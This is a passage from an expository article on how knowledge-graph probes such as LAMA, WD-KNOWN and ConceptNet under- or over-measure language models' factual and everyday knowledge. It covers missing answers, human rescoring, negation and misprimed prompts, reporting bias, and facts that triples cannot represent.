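- The program recognises each true answer with probability ℓ, which Yang and colleagues call its strength.
- The program puts the answers it accepts ahead of the others, in random order within each group.
- Whether an answer is missing has no bearing on whether the program recognises it.

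If *N*, β and ℓ are not too small, the expected score is close to

MRR ≈ (ln ℓ + ln β + ln(*N* + 2) + 0.577) ÷ (β(*N* + 1))

The expected MRR therefore grows with the logarithm of the program's strength, so it rises more slowly as the program improves. If a question has 43 true answers and 35% of them are missing from the graph, a program that recognises half of the true answers has an expected MRR of about 0.17, and a perfect program has only 0.22.

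P@1 is even less sensitive. With the same numbers, their more exact formula gives about 6.5% for both programs. The perfect program ranks all 43 true answers at the top in random order. About 15 of them are missing from the graph and stay in the ranking, so each recorded answer has roughly a one in 16 chance of coming first. The weaker program misses half of the recorded answers but also half of the unrecorded ones that would compete with them, and the two effects cancel out.

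Forty-three answers is a lot for a probe. With three true answers, the same formula gives about 59% for the perfect program and 38% for the weaker one, so the difference is still easy to see. When a relation has only one true answer, such as place of birth, there are no other true answers missing from the graph to compete with the recorded one. A real model also tends to put common true answers first rather than order them at random, and common answers are more likely to be in the graph.

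When the average score hardly changes, the weaker program can rank higher by chance. For the example with 43 answers, Yang and colleagues calculate that keeping the risk of a wrong ranking at 5% requires at least 1,140 questions if one program recognises 70% of the true answers and the other 75%. If the gap is one percentage point, it requires 28,500.

More questions don't help if the last assumption fails. Suppose two programs are equally strong overall, but one is better at identifying the answers missing from the graph. That program ranks more unrecorded answers above the recorded ones, so its expected score is lower. This could easily happen to a language model, which is trained on much text that nobody turned into triples.

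Testing the theory requires a graph with no missing facts, so Yang and colleagues generated an artificial family tree with 6,004 entities and 192,532 facts, all of which a logic program could deduce. They removed facts at random and scored 18 models against both the full and the reduced set of answers. The scores flattened as predicted, and flattened more when more facts were missing. With 75% of the facts left, some versions of one model did better than a rival on the full set but worse on the reduced one. The distortion was smaller with measures that penalise a fall from first to second place less heavily than MRR does. The family tree's relations are unusually regular, so the size of the effect could differ on Wikidata.

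### Rescoring answers by hand

For real graphs, people can check the answers instead. In *Do Pre-trained Models Benefit Knowledge Graph Completion?*, Lv, Lin and colleagues (2022) investigated why programs built on language models did so badly at completing graphs. One task was to name a place in England. The top answers included Lancashire, Suffolk and Sunderland, which are all correct, but the only answer that counted was Pontefract, which ranked 14th.

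Lv and colleagues sampled 200 triples from the test set of each graph and collected every program's top answer. Three students judged the answers without knowing which program had produced them, and they discussed any disagreements until they reached a common verdict. In this selection of results, TuckER and RotatE learn only from the graph, while KG-BERT and PKGC (Lv and colleagues' own program) also use a language model:

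| Program | Wikidata, closed-world | Wikidata, by hand | Freebase, closed-world | Freebase, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuckER | 18.3% | 33.0% | 22.8% | 51.0% |
| RotatE | 12.3% | 30.5% | 17.7% | 53.0% |
| KG-BERT | 11.9% | 35.5% | 13.9% | 47.5% |
| PKGC with definitions | 23.0% | 47.5% | 26.1% | 62.5% |

Every program in the table gained at least 14 points, and KG-BERT's score tripled on both graphs. Lv and colleagues estimate that, on average, more than 30% of true answers had been wrongly counted as false. On the Wikidata sample, KG-BERT moved from last place in this table to second, but with 200 answers, its 2.5-point lead over TuckER could be chance, and it stayed last on Freebase. PKGC's lead over TuckER on Wikidata is clearer. It grew from 4.7 points to 14.5, which fits the prediction that closed-world scoring lowers scores most for programs that draw on facts from outside the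 graph.

The relations with the most wrongly rejected answers included "diplomatic relation", "profession" and "contains", which can have many true objects for a single subject. Missing triples affected yes-or-no questions about a given triple much less. Only about 5% of the supposedly false triples were true, because replacing one part of a true triple rarely produces another true one.

### WD-KNOWN and BERT's new facts

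Two studies from 2023 used human judges to see what language models know beyond Wikidata. The models are now old, so the results are outdated as a measure of what language models can do, but they provide rare evidence about *b*.

Veseli, Singhania and colleagues first built WD-KNOWN, a random sample of 3.99 million Wikidata facts about nearly three million subjects. It covers LAMA's 41 relations, with up to 100,000 subjects for each. Unlike LAMA, it includes answers of any length and subjects without a Wikipedia article.

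Someone who wants to add facts to a graph needs them to be nearly always right, so Veseli and colleagues did not use P@1. They sorted a model's answers by probability and went down the list for as long as at least 90% of the answers were correct. The score is the share of the facts that the model gets through in this way. For BERT-large, the change of sample made an enormous difference to some relations:

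| Relation | LAMA | WD-KNOWN |
|---|---|---|
| manufacturer | 86% | 3% |
| capital of | 81% | 0.6% |
| developer | 64% | 4% |
| headquarters | 52% | 4% |
| native language | 68% | 61% |
| languages spoken | 33% | 26% |

Part of the drop occurs because about 47% of the answers in WD-KNOWN are longer than one entry in BERT's vocabulary, so BERT could not produce them. The other main difference is that WD-KNOWN has far more obscure subjects. Accuracy on languages held up well because there are only a few common ones and a person's name often suggests the language.

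WD-KNOWN is a better sample of recorded facts, but it still measures only *a*. To study unrecorded facts, Veseli and colleagues drew 10,000 subjects with no recorded value for each relation, across seven relations, and used improved versions of BERT to fill the gaps. They kept only answers above a probability threshold, set so that 90% of such answers were correct on recorded facts. Crowd workers then looked up 50 answers per relation on the web.

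| Relation | Gaps with a confident answer | Judged true | With evidence | Only plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| citizenship | 28% | 90% | 52% | 38% |
| native language | 86% | 82% | 48% | 34% |
| languages spoken | 77% | 82% | 46% | 36% |
| headquarters | 8% | 82% | 34% | 48% |
| original language of a film | 37% | 76% | 56% | 20% |
| developer | 2% | 62% | 50% | 12% |
| manufacturer | 0.8% | 22% | 20% | 2% |

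Multiplying the first two columns gives a rough minimum for *b*. For native language, it is 0.86 × 0.82 ≈ 71%. Wikidata records a native language for only about 3% of people, so *a* has little effect on the total, and BERT's coverage of this relation would be at least 0.97 × 0.71 ≈ 69%. For developers, the minimum for *b* is about 1%, though BERT may have known more developers than its confident answers show.

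Only 16% of the judged subjects for the native-language relation had an English Wikipedia article, so it would be odd to say that BERT knew the native languages of millions of people it had never read about. One subject with an article was the Canadian football player Marcus Adams, but his article doesn't mention a native language. BERT answered "English", which was a reasonable inference. Veseli and colleagues call this generalisation and consider it useful for completing a graph. But in a probe meant to count known facts, it is the same kind of guessing from names that inflated LAMA scores. The judges may have relied on names too, since they rated a third of the native-language answers as plausible without finding evidence.

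### Eight hundred answers from GPT-3

Veseli, Razniewski and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT*, repeated the exercise with GPT-3, a much larger model. They showed it eight solved examples of a relation, asked it about subjects with no recorded value, and again kept only confident answers. Crowd workers judged 800 of these answers, covering 16 relations, on a scale from "correct" to "false", and answers judged "likely" also counted as correct.

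| Relation | Gaps with a confident answer | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| official language | 42% | 100% |
| developer | 6% | 94% |
| place of foundation | 9% | 92% |
| languages spoken | 57% | 92% |
| language of a work | 73% | 92% |
| country of jurisdiction | 76% | 88% |
| continent | 62% | 88% |
| host country | 53% | 88% |
| citizenship | 5% | 82% |
| original language of a film | 24% | 82% |
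| native language | 49% | 82% |
| shares border with | 14% | 72% |
| named after | 22% | 64% |
| country of origin | 49% | 30% |
| owner | 6% | 24% |
| capital | 11% | 14% |

From these results, Veseli and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 could add 27 million statements to Wikidata at 90% precision, for about $168,000. The 90% is an average weighted by the number of statements each relation would gain, and the unweighted average is 74%. Two thirds of the statements would give the language of a work, such as the fact that a paper called "Architecture and secondary structure of an entire HIV-1 RNA genome" is in English, which is clear from the title.

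The bottom of the table is the best evidence against assuming that *b* equals *a*. Veseli and colleagues chose each relation's probability threshold from a range where 75–95% of GPT-3's answers were correct on recorded facts. At the same thresholds, only 24% of its answers about unrecorded owners and 14% of those about unrecorded capitals were correct. Places with no recorded capital are probably obscure, and some may not have a capital at all. If each relation had about 50 judged answers, the individual percentages could be off by ten points or more, but errors of that size are far too small to explain these gaps.

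### Newer methods, errors and outdated facts

More recently, *OMNIA* (Ieng, Sahri and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to help find triples missing from graphs that a language model had extracted from text. The program groups subjects that share a relation and object. If two drugs inhibit the same virus, anything recorded about one becomes a candidate fact about the other. A statistical filter that needs little compute removes unlikely candidates, and a language model judges whether the rest are true. This improved F1 by up to 23 points over earlier methods at telling true triples from false ones. OMNIA only recombines subjects, relations and objects already in the graph, so it could not name a father who has no entry there.

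The paper's main example also shows that adding a triple missing relative to the source text can make a graph less accurate. Ieng and colleagues derive the missing triple (chloroquine, treats, sars-cov-2) from a report that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved emergency use of chloroquine for COVID-19. The FDA withdrew that authorisation in June 2020 because the drug was unlikely to work.

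Recorded triples can also be wrong. A manual check of YAGO, another large graph, found that 95% of its facts were correct. If 5% of a probe's recorded answers are wrong, a model that knows every true answer scores 95%. These errors matter more as models improve. They could explain at most an eighth of the failures of a model that scores 60%, but up to five-sevenths of the failures of one that scores 93%. Sometimes a model learns the same error from its training text and gets credit for repeating it.

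The number of errors in Wikidata is hard to estimate. Razniewski and colleagues counted about 20,400 statements that editors had marked as outdated or false but left in place. That is under 0.002% of the graph, and it includes only errors that somebody noticed and flagged.

Other facts are true only for a time. Wikidata records in a qualifier that Albert Einstein's German citizenship ended in 1933, but a template that uses only the subject and object loses the date. Completeness statements can also become outdated. If a list of Einstein's own papers was complete in 2018, it probably still is, whereas a list of books about Einstein would need regular updates.

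On WD-KNOWN, GPT-3 gave "Antarctica" as the continent of Hillary Canyon, but the recorded answer was "North America". An undersea canyon of that name lies in the Ross Sea, off Antarctica, so GPT-3 may have been right and the graph wrong.

### What human judges can correct

A judge with web access could probably have settled the question about Hillary Canyon. Judges can also accept true answers that the graph lacks, different spellings of the same name, and correct answers broader than the recorded one. In the example with 1,000 facts, they would find that 180 of the model's 280 unrecorded statements are true, which would raise its measured precision from 53% to the correct 83%.

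Answers about names that several people share are harder to check. Asked for John Gruber's employer, GPT-3 answered "Daring Fireball", the blog of a well-known technology writer with that name. The recorded answers were Pittsburgh newspapers and the Pittsburgh Pirates baseball team, so the question was evidently about a different John Gruber. A judge who sees only the name could easily accept the wrong man's employer.

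The verdicts also depend on what evidence the judges can find. Just over half of the gaps in the GPT-3 study concerned the languages of works, which are easy to check, but evidence about an obscure person's native language may not be online. In the BERT study, precision for headquarters is 34% if only answers with evidence count as correct, but 82% if plausible answers count too. Veseli, Singhania and colleagues also judged the answers themselves. They agreed with the crowd workers on 94% of the answers when the choice was true or false, but on only 69% when using the five-point scale, which separates evidence from plausibility.

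Human judges can't tell from a correct answer whether the model had stored the fact or produced the answer by chance, and they can't assess stored facts that the model doesn't output. Both human studies examined only answers above a confidence threshold, so they missed any stored facts below it.

Judging also doesn't determine the denominator of coverage, which is the total number of facts. In the example, judging shows that the model knows 500 facts, but we can calculate its coverage as 50% only because the example gives the total as 1,000. A real tester would have to estimate the total. If that estimate were too low by the same proportion as the one for Mexican cathedrals, it would be about 690 facts, and the model's coverage would appear to be 73%.

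## Everyday knowledge: what ConceptNet probes measure

Most relations between everyday things have many true objects, so unrecorded answers matter a great deal in the ConceptNet part of LAMA. A pond, for example, has many uses.

### Volunteers' sentences as prompts

The 11,458 ConceptNet facts in LAMA belong to 16 relations, including UsedFor, CapableOf and HasProperty. Each prompt is a sentence that a volunteer wrote for Open Mind Common Sense, with the object blanked out. In "Birds have ___", for example, the answer is "feathers". If several sentences expressed the same fact, Petroni and colleagues picked one at random.

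Each fact therefore has its own wording, including any mistakes the volunteers made, as in "You are likely to find a overflow in a ___".

In these now-dated results, BERT-large had the highest score, 19.2%, and no model outside the BERT family scored above 6.2%. Always guessing a relation's most common answers scores 4.8% on ConceptNet and 22.0% on T-REx, so BERT-large was 14 points ahead of guessing on everyday facts but only 10 points ahead on Wikidata facts. Some of that lead may come from hints in the prompt sentences, which the guessing strategy ignores.

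A model can get better at encyclopedic facts and worse at everyday ones. In *Entities as Experts* (2020), Févry, Baldini Soares and colleagues trained a network with BERT-base's architecture on Wikipedia, having it fill in only mentions of entities, such as people and places. It scored 10.4% on ConceptNet, while the original BERT-base scored 15.6%. A version with a separate memory for each of a million entities scored six points higher than BERT-base on T-REx, but only 10.7% on ConceptNet. Févry and colleagues explain that ConceptNet's answers are mostly words like "fly", "cry" and "happy", which do not name entities. BERT was also trained on thousands of books, and leaving them out may have contributed to the drop.

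### Ten items

Petroni and colleagues printed ten randomly chosen ConceptNet items with BERT-large's top answers:

| Prompt | Recorded answer | BERT-large's first three |
|---|---|---|
| Ravens can ___ | fly | fly, fight, kill |
| You are likely to find a overflow in a ___ | drain | sewer, canal, toilet |
| Joke would make you want to ___ | laugh | cry, die, laugh |
| Sometimes virus causes ___ | infection | disease, cancer, infection |
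| Birds have ___ | feathers | wings, nests, feathers |
| Typing requires ___ | speed | patience, precision, registration |
| Time is ___ | finite | short, passing, precious |
| You would celebrate because you are ___ | alive | happy, human, alive |
| Skills can be ___ | taught | acquired, useful, learned |
| A pond is for ___ | fish | swimming, fishing, bathing |

BERT ranked the recorded answer first only once, for the ravens, but most of its other first choices are true or at least sensible. Viruses cause disease, people swim in ponds, and "happy" is arguably a better reason to celebrate than "alive". The one fairly clear mistake is "cry" for what a joke makes you want to do, so a lenient marker might accept nine of the ten answers.

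LAMA removes other recorded answers before ranking, so a model that predicts "swimming" as the use of a pond loses a point only if no volunteer happened to record swimming as another use.

*COMET-ATOMIC 2020* (Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger check with a different model, in which GPT-2 XL was given 5,000 combinations of subject and relation from ConceptNet and produced the object for each. Its answers scored 0.04 against the recorded ones on BLEU-1, which measures shared words on a scale from 0 to 1, yet crowd workers accepted 50.3% of them. The workers were fairly generous, because an answer passed if it was "sometimes" true, but most of the acceptable answers were clearly not the recorded ones.

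### How well could a person do?

Suppose 100 volunteers complete "A pond is for ___". In this invented example, 35 write "fish", 25 "swimming", 20 "ducks", 10 "skating" and 10 "boats". The probe keeps one volunteer's sentence, chosen at random. A model that always gives the most popular answer will match it 35% of the time, and no strategy can do better. The chance that a second volunteer, also chosen at random, would match it is

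0.35² + 0.25² + 0.20² + 0.10² + 0.10² ≈ 0.25

An ordinary person would therefore score about 25% on this item, even though none of the 100 answers is wrong. For a birthplace, everyone who knows the fact gives the same answer, so the same sum is 1. Petroni and colleagues report no human score for the ConceptNet items, so it is hard to tell whether 19.2% is far below what a person would get or close to it.

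Accepting more answers as correct would help, but nobody can list every use of a pond or every property of time. Everyday statements also depend on circumstances in a way that facts like Dante's birthplace do not. For example, time seems short in an exam but long in a waiting room.

One way to avoid this is to present whole statements and ask for a judgement on each. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) does this with 4,407 statements and scores people and models in the same way. The choice of statements still affects the scores. Mistral-Large, for example, scored 85.7 on statements about the physical world and 79.1 on social ones.

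### Negated and misprimed prompts

A model that completes "Birds can ___" with "fly" may have learned what birds do, or only that the two words often occur together. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) tried to tell these possibilities apart by making small changes to LAMA's prompts.

Their first change was to add a negation, as in "Birds cannot ___". For ConceptNet, they used 2,996 sentences that were easy to negate because they were very short or contained a phrase like "is a type of". They assumed that the correct answers to the original and negated prompts would differ. BERT-large gave the same top answer to both for 31.3% of the ConceptNet pairs, and the original ELMo did so for 63.5%. BERT-large still put "fly" first for "Birds cannot ___", with a probability of about 74%, compared with about 61% for "Birds can ___".

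Kassner and Schütze counted every answer that a model repeated after "not", whether the original answer was right or wrong, so these percentages are not error rates. Repeating a false answer after "not" produces a true sentence. With everyday facts, the same can sometimes happen with a true answer, since "time is short" and "time is not short" can each be true in different situations.

Their second change was to put a misleading word in front of the prompt, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". They call this mispriming, after psychological priming experiments, in which one word influences the response to the next. They used only questions that BERT-large had originally answered correctly, so its score without a misprime would be 100%.

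| What came before the prompt | ConceptNet (146 items) | T-REx, many-to-one (7,034 items) |
|---|---|---|
| a random word | 48% | 78% |
| the answer to another question about the same relation | 40% | 52% |
| a wrong answer that BERT had ranked highly | 17% | 40% |
| the same wrong answer, then 20 neutral sentences | 29% | 59% |

Adding a single random word before the prompt halved BERT's ConceptNet score. BERT's recall of everyday facts seems to have been easier to disrupt than its recall of Wikidata facts, perhaps because more answers were close to the top one in probability, though 146 items is a small sample. Some prompts in this test also have more than one true answer. After "Talk?", for example, BERT's top answer was that birds can talk, which is true of parrots.

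A graph like ConceptNet cannot supply the answers for a negated test, because nearly all its statements are positive. It has a few negative relations, such as NotDesires and NotCapableOf, but they contain few statements. In ATOMIC 2020, Hwang and colleagues' own graph, NotDesires accounts for 2,838 of 1.33 million statements. Marking "Birds cannot ___" would require a list of things that birds can't do. An ability's absence from CapableOf doesn't show that birds lack it, because many true triples are missing from the graph. A complete list would also be endless, since birds cannot vote, type or do countless other things. Kassner and Schütze avoided the problem by comparing two answers from the same model, which requires no answer key. For the ConceptNet misprimes, they had to remove correct words by hand.

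They also tested whether BERT could learn negation if its training text contained enough of it. They trained a new BERT-base on an artificial language with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. It memorised about 90% of them but did no better than chance on new ones. After further training on sentences labelled true or false, it classified every new sentence correctly. The shortage of negative sentences in ordinary text therefore probably does not fully explain BERT's difficulty with negation.

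### Negation and distraction in recent models

Newer models still have trouble with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" They counted only cases where the model had correctly answered the question without the negation, so repeating that answer was always a mistake. On average across the benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer 52% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 40% of the time, with all eight models falling between 37% and 71%. When the models changed their answer, they nearly always chose something of the right type, such as another city.

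Models were more likely to repeat an answer when they were more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues examined the internal workings of four open models and found a likely reason. The word "not" weakens retrieval of the original answer and strengthens a favoured alternative, such as Paris, but the model can still give the original answer if its support is strong enough. A model can therefore fail a negated question because it has learned the fact well, so such questions are a poor measure of its knowledge.

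People also rarely ask what isn't the capital of Spain, and a model might treat the "not" as a slip. None of the six benchmarks uses ConceptNet facts, so the rates for everyday knowledge could differ. The form of the negation matters too. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy for a negative prefix and the word "not", even when they mean the same thing.

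Distraction also affects recent models. Asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, some well-known models recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 requests that cannot work as described, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and surrounded the flaw with numbers that could prompt a calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, noticed the flaw and declined to go along with it 54.8% of the time. Eight models scored below 30%. Wu and colleagues revised and selected the requests to make a strong model fail, so these figures do not show how often the problem occurs in normal use.

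When Wu and colleagues removed the misleading task and asked about the underlying fact, the models could often supply it. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had the knowledge but did not apply it. This is convincing for the cases they re-tested, in which the model had already mentioned the problem before going along with the request. The re-test is weaker evidence about requests where the model gave no sign of noticing the problem, which made up 31% of the total for Claude Opus 4.7.

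### Facts too obvious to write down

People seldom write down that a car wash requires a car, because readers already know it. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme described how the frequency of things in text differs from their frequency in the world. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" occurs 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Were late" occurs 15 times as often as "were on time". Phrases like "his eyes" occur 18.5 million times and phrases like "his spleen" 47,000 times, though nearly everyone has both.

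In 2006, for example, the United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes, but the web text mentions plane crashes more than twice as often.

Gordon and Van Durme give two main reasons. Speakers leave out what the listener already knows, a habit the philosopher Paul Grice described as part of his maxim of quantity. They also prefer to talk about what is interesting, so they would mention a pencil's colour if it is blue but not if it is yellow.

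This affects both the model and the graph in a ConceptNet probe. The model learns from text that omits obvious facts, and a graph extracted from such text would omit them too. Open Mind Common Sense tried to avoid this by asking people for obvious facts directly. But its volunteers still had to think of them, and some facts, such as that solid objects keep their shape overnight, are so basic that they probably occurred to few people.

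Text can imply obvious facts without stating them. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people usually have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. A language model could learn such facts by combining many of these hints.

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that early models overcame this bias only partly. They compared how often people do things with how often text mentions them and the probability the models assign them. On a measure where 0 is a perfect match with reality, raw text counts scored 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 3.77. The models were more accurate than the text on some common actions, such as eating and blinking, but exaggerated rare ones, such as dying, even more than the text did. Given a story about a man turning on a tap, for example, GPT-2 XL continued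 it with his blood spraying everywhere. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) also links reporting bias to models' difficulty in telling likely events from unlikely ones.

Larger models did much better, at least on colours. Google's book collection contains "green banana" more often than "yellow banana", and RoBERTa's top answer for the colour of most bananas was green. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) introduced a fairer test, CoDa, by asking people about the colours of objects instead of taking the answers from text. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, ran it on larger models. For the 198 objects with one typical colour, the results were:

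| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| counting phrases in books | 43.9% |
| RoBERTa-large | 42.9% |
| smallest GPT-3, five examples | 19.7% |
| largest GPT-3, five examples | 82.3% |
| largest PaLM, five examples | 80.8% |

Liu and colleagues examined ten of PaLM's errors and considered only one, a red picnic basket, a clear mistake. As the models grew, their answers moved closer to human judgements than to the phrase counts. However, colour is only one property, and a longer passage could state an object's colour without using the short phrases the researchers counted. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) offers a more pessimistic view of models that combine images and text, since caption writers also leave out the obvious.

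### Which everyday facts the lists include

The score also depends on what a graph's creators counted as everyday knowledge. In *Dimensions of Commonsense Knowledge*, Ilievski, Oltramari and colleagues (2021) compared 20 sources and sorted their relations into 13 groups, or "dimensions". The table gives the number of links in thousands for ConceptNet, the original ATOMIC from 2018, and the part of Wikidata that they consider common sense. The last column shows RoBERTa-large's accuracy on three-option questions generated from several graphs, where guessing would score 33%.

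| Dimension | ConceptNet | ATOMIC | Wikidata subset | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word forms and origins | 704 | none | 0.5 | 90.1% |
| similarity | 255 | none | 1 | 65.6% |
| difference | 22 | none | 7 | 77.3% |
| categories | 244 | none | 73 | 57.0% |
| parts and wholes | 19 | none | 8 | 67.5% |
| location | 28 | none | 0.5 | 56.9% |
| creation | 0.3 | none | 0.2 | 82.4% |
| use | 69 | none | 2 | 67.9% |
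| desires and goals | 20 | 244 | none | 48.0% |
| qualities | 9 | 143 | 1 | 45.5% |
| time and causes | 71 | 346 | 3 | 47.2% |
| comparison | none | none | none | not tested |
| other | 1,969 | none | 6 | 37.6% |

ConceptNet covers 12 of the 13 dimensions, but very unevenly. More than half of its links are in "other", mostly under the vague relation RelatedTo, and only about 0.3% describe qualities. The Wikidata subset consists mainly of category links, such as a sandwich wrap being street food. Only one of the 20 sources, WebChild, explicitly includes comparisons, such as a lion being larger than a hyena. A probe built on ConceptNet's relations therefore has none for comparisons.

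RoBERTa's accuracy ranges from 38% to 90% across relations, so a tester could change its overall score substantially by changing the mix of relations. Some of the variation arises because the questions based on ATOMIC were harder. The figure for creation is based on only 17 questions.

ATOMIC 2020 has 23 relations, of which nine are about social interaction, seven about physical things and seven about events. Hwang and colleagues, who built it, left out synonyms, categories and other facts that they thought models could already produce. They added facts that ConceptNet mostly lacks, such as how other people react to an event. For example, if X votes for Y, Y feels grateful. The largest new relations are ObjectUse and HinderedBy. HinderedBy records what could prevent something, such as an allergy that stops X from adopting a cat. ConceptNet has a similar relation, ObstructedBy, but Hwang and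 colleagues did not match the two.

ObjectUse also includes unusual uses, such as wearing a popcorn bucket as a hat. Crowd workers accepted 82.3% of its statements, compared with 96.3% for ConceptNet's UsedFor, probably because some of the unusual uses seemed far-fetched. Even people who agree on the facts can disagree about whether an object is "for" a particular use.

ConceptNet and the two ATOMIC graphs have little in common apart from copied statements. ATOMIC 2020 contains 47.8% of ConceptNet's commonsense statements, mainly because Hwang and colleagues copied 172,000 of them. ConceptNet contains 9.3% of ATOMIC 2020. The original ATOMIC, which has no copied statements, shares at most 0.3% with ConceptNet in either direction. *ATOMIC* (2018) reports that ConceptNet contains 25% of ATOMIC's events, so the two graphs often mention the same event but record different things about it.

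Ilievski and colleagues measured overlap as

overlap = triples in both graphs ÷ triples in either graph

ConceptNet and the Wikidata subset shared 2,386 triples, or 0.07%. Treating all relations in the same dimension as equal raised the overlap only to 0.08%, and no shared triple described a quality. The true overlap is probably higher, because the comparison required identical labels and would miss the same idea in different words. Even so, a model's score on one of these graphs is weak evidence of how it would score on another.

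Crowd workers accepted 50.3% of GPT-2 XL's answers for ConceptNet but 36.6% for ATOMIC 2020, and only 1.3% of its 378 answers for ATOMIC 2020's HinderedBy relation. After the model was trained on ATOMIC 2020 statements whose subjects did not appear in the test, its acceptance rate on that graph rose to 72.5% overall. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the model may already have encoded much of the knowledge and learned from the examples how to express it. A model can therefore score low on an unfamiliar relation partly because it misunderstands the prompt.

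### Reading a low or a high score

A low score on LAMA's ConceptNet items can mean that a model lacks everyday knowledge or that it gives other true answers. Marking the answers by hand would distinguish the two. The second explanation seems more likely for a current model, since much older models did well on colours.

A moderately high score means that a model often picks the same word as the volunteers. This is some evidence of knowledge and a fair basis for comparing models on the same items, but the car-wash requests show that a model can have a fact available and not use it. A score near 100% would probably mean that the model had memorised the volunteers' sentences, which have been public for years, because even people who know what ponds are for could not predict which use a particular volunteer wrote down.

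## Relations that no schema includes

ConceptNet has no relation for comparisons, so it would not record that a lion is larger than a hyena even if volunteers filled every gap in its existing lists. Adding a "larger than" relation could fix this. Other knowledge is hard to write as a subject, a relation and an object, so adding relations does little to capture it.

### Relations that nobody has added

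Wikidata has no obvious property for who paid a person's school fees, although the fact about Douglas Adams's stepmother would make two perfectly good triples:

(stepmother, paid school fees of, Douglas Adams)

(stepmother, paid school fees of, Susan)

These leave out only that the schools were private. *Linking Surface Facts to Large-Scale Knowledge Graphs* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2023) gives a more ordinary example. The basketball player Michael Jordan grew up in Wilmington, but Wikidata has no property for "grew up in". Its "residence" property comes close if an editor adds the dates of Jordan's childhood there, but someone who knows only that he grew up in Wilmington has no dates to enter.

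A new Wikidata property starts as a public proposal, and Wikidata's *Property proposal/Sister projects* sets out the steps. Proposers first check that the property doesn't already exist and whether it matches a field in one of Wikipedia's fact boxes, so that a program could copy the data across. They then fill in a form with a description, some examples and often a planned use, and other editors support or oppose the proposal. According to Fraunhofer's *Properties in Wikidata*, which summarises Wikidata's help page, a proposal needs some supporters and few or no opponents. After at least a week, an administrator or a "property creator" (an editor with special rights) can create the property.

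Expected use matters in these discussions. In 2019, an editor proposed a property for recording which version of an image a statement refers to, because map coordinates become wrong if someone later crops the map. One editor slightly supported it, though they had never encountered the problem in 15 years. Another slightly opposed it because they saw no need, but offered to reconsider if someone showed a clear one. The proposal was put on hold in 2020, mainly because image versions had no unique identifiers.

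Other proposals are meant to replace awkward workarounds. Koutsiana, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Agreeing and Disagreeing in Collaborative Knowledge Graph Construction*, mention one for "number of penalty kicks scored". Editors had been using the same qualifier twice in World Cup data, once for ordinary goals and once for penalties, and the results looked strange.

These rules make sense for a database, because every property needs documentation and upkeep, and two properties with nearly the same meaning make searches unreliable. But the rules favour relations whose values somebody has already collected, as in Wikipedia's fact boxes. A proposal for "paid school fees of" would probably fail, because few published sources record such payments. Wikidata's encyclopedic slant therefore affects which relations it includes as well as which subjects it covers.

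Wikidata still has over 10,000 properties, according to Koutsiana and colleagues, who also counted 10,009 proposal discussions involving 3,058 editors up to November 2021. LAMA's 41 Wikidata relations are about 0.4% of those properties, and KAMEL's 234 are about 2%. Many relations that a probe leaves out are therefore already in Wikidata, and a tester could include them by writing more templates. To test "grew up in", someone would first have to extend the graph.

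### Knowledge that does not fit a triple

Much of what people know about baking bread is harder to record. The examples in this table are invented, and so are the relations.

| Type of knowledge | Example | Attempt at triples | What the triples leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| condition | Dough rises quickly if the kitchen is warm. | (dough, rises, quickly) | the condition |
| exception | Bread needs yeast, except for soda bread. | (bread, needs, yeast), (soda bread, does not need, yeast) | that the second triple overrides the first |
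| degree | The dough should feel slightly sticky. | (dough, texture, sticky) | "slightly" |
| procedure | Knead the dough until it is smooth, let it rise, then bake it. | (baking bread, has step, kneading), and so on | the order, and when to stop kneading |
| cause with several parts | The loaf was flat because the yeast was old and the dough had little time. Either problem alone would have done no harm. | (flat loaf, cause, old yeast), (flat loaf, cause, short rising time) | that it took both |
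| what would have happened otherwise | With fresh yeast, the loaf would have risen. | (loaf, result of baking, risen) | that it did not rise |

The last attempt is worse than incomplete, because the triple is false.

Wikidata's qualifiers solve some of these problems. To record that water boils at 100 °C at normal sea-level pressure, an editor can enter the temperature as the object and the pressure as a qualifier. This works because the condition is a single value. The warmth of the kitchen could also be entered as a temperature. "If the dough has doubled in size by the time the oven is hot" is harder to record because the condition involves two things and their timing, while a qualifier takes one value and cannot have qualifiers of its own.

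An editor can represent more of these relations by adding nodes. For the flat loaf, the editor could create a node called "old yeast combined with short rising time", link both factors to it as parts, and make the combination the cause. For the procedure, each step could have its own node and a link to the next step. The editor could even create a node for the rise that never happened and mark it as hypothetical.

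With enough extra nodes, a graph can represent almost anything, but the knowledge is spread over several triples, none of which makes much sense alone. Only users who know the conventions can interpret them. For example, a reader cannot tell from the word "part" that both factors were necessary.

Probes usually turn one triple at a time into a prompt, so they can miss this kind of knowledge even if Wikidata's editors have found a way to record it. "The loaf was flat because of ___" is a reasonable prompt, but no model would complete it with the name of an entry that an editor invented to join two causes. Templates that use only the subject and object also drop the qualifiers, and KAMEL excludes relations that need them.

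### Taking relations from the text

Open information extraction avoids a fixed list of relations by copying each relation from the sentence. ReVerb, a program from 2011, looks for a phrase built around a verb, such as "grew up in", and takes the noun phrases on either side as subject and object. It drops phrases that occur with very few different subject-object pairs, since these are often too specific to be useful.

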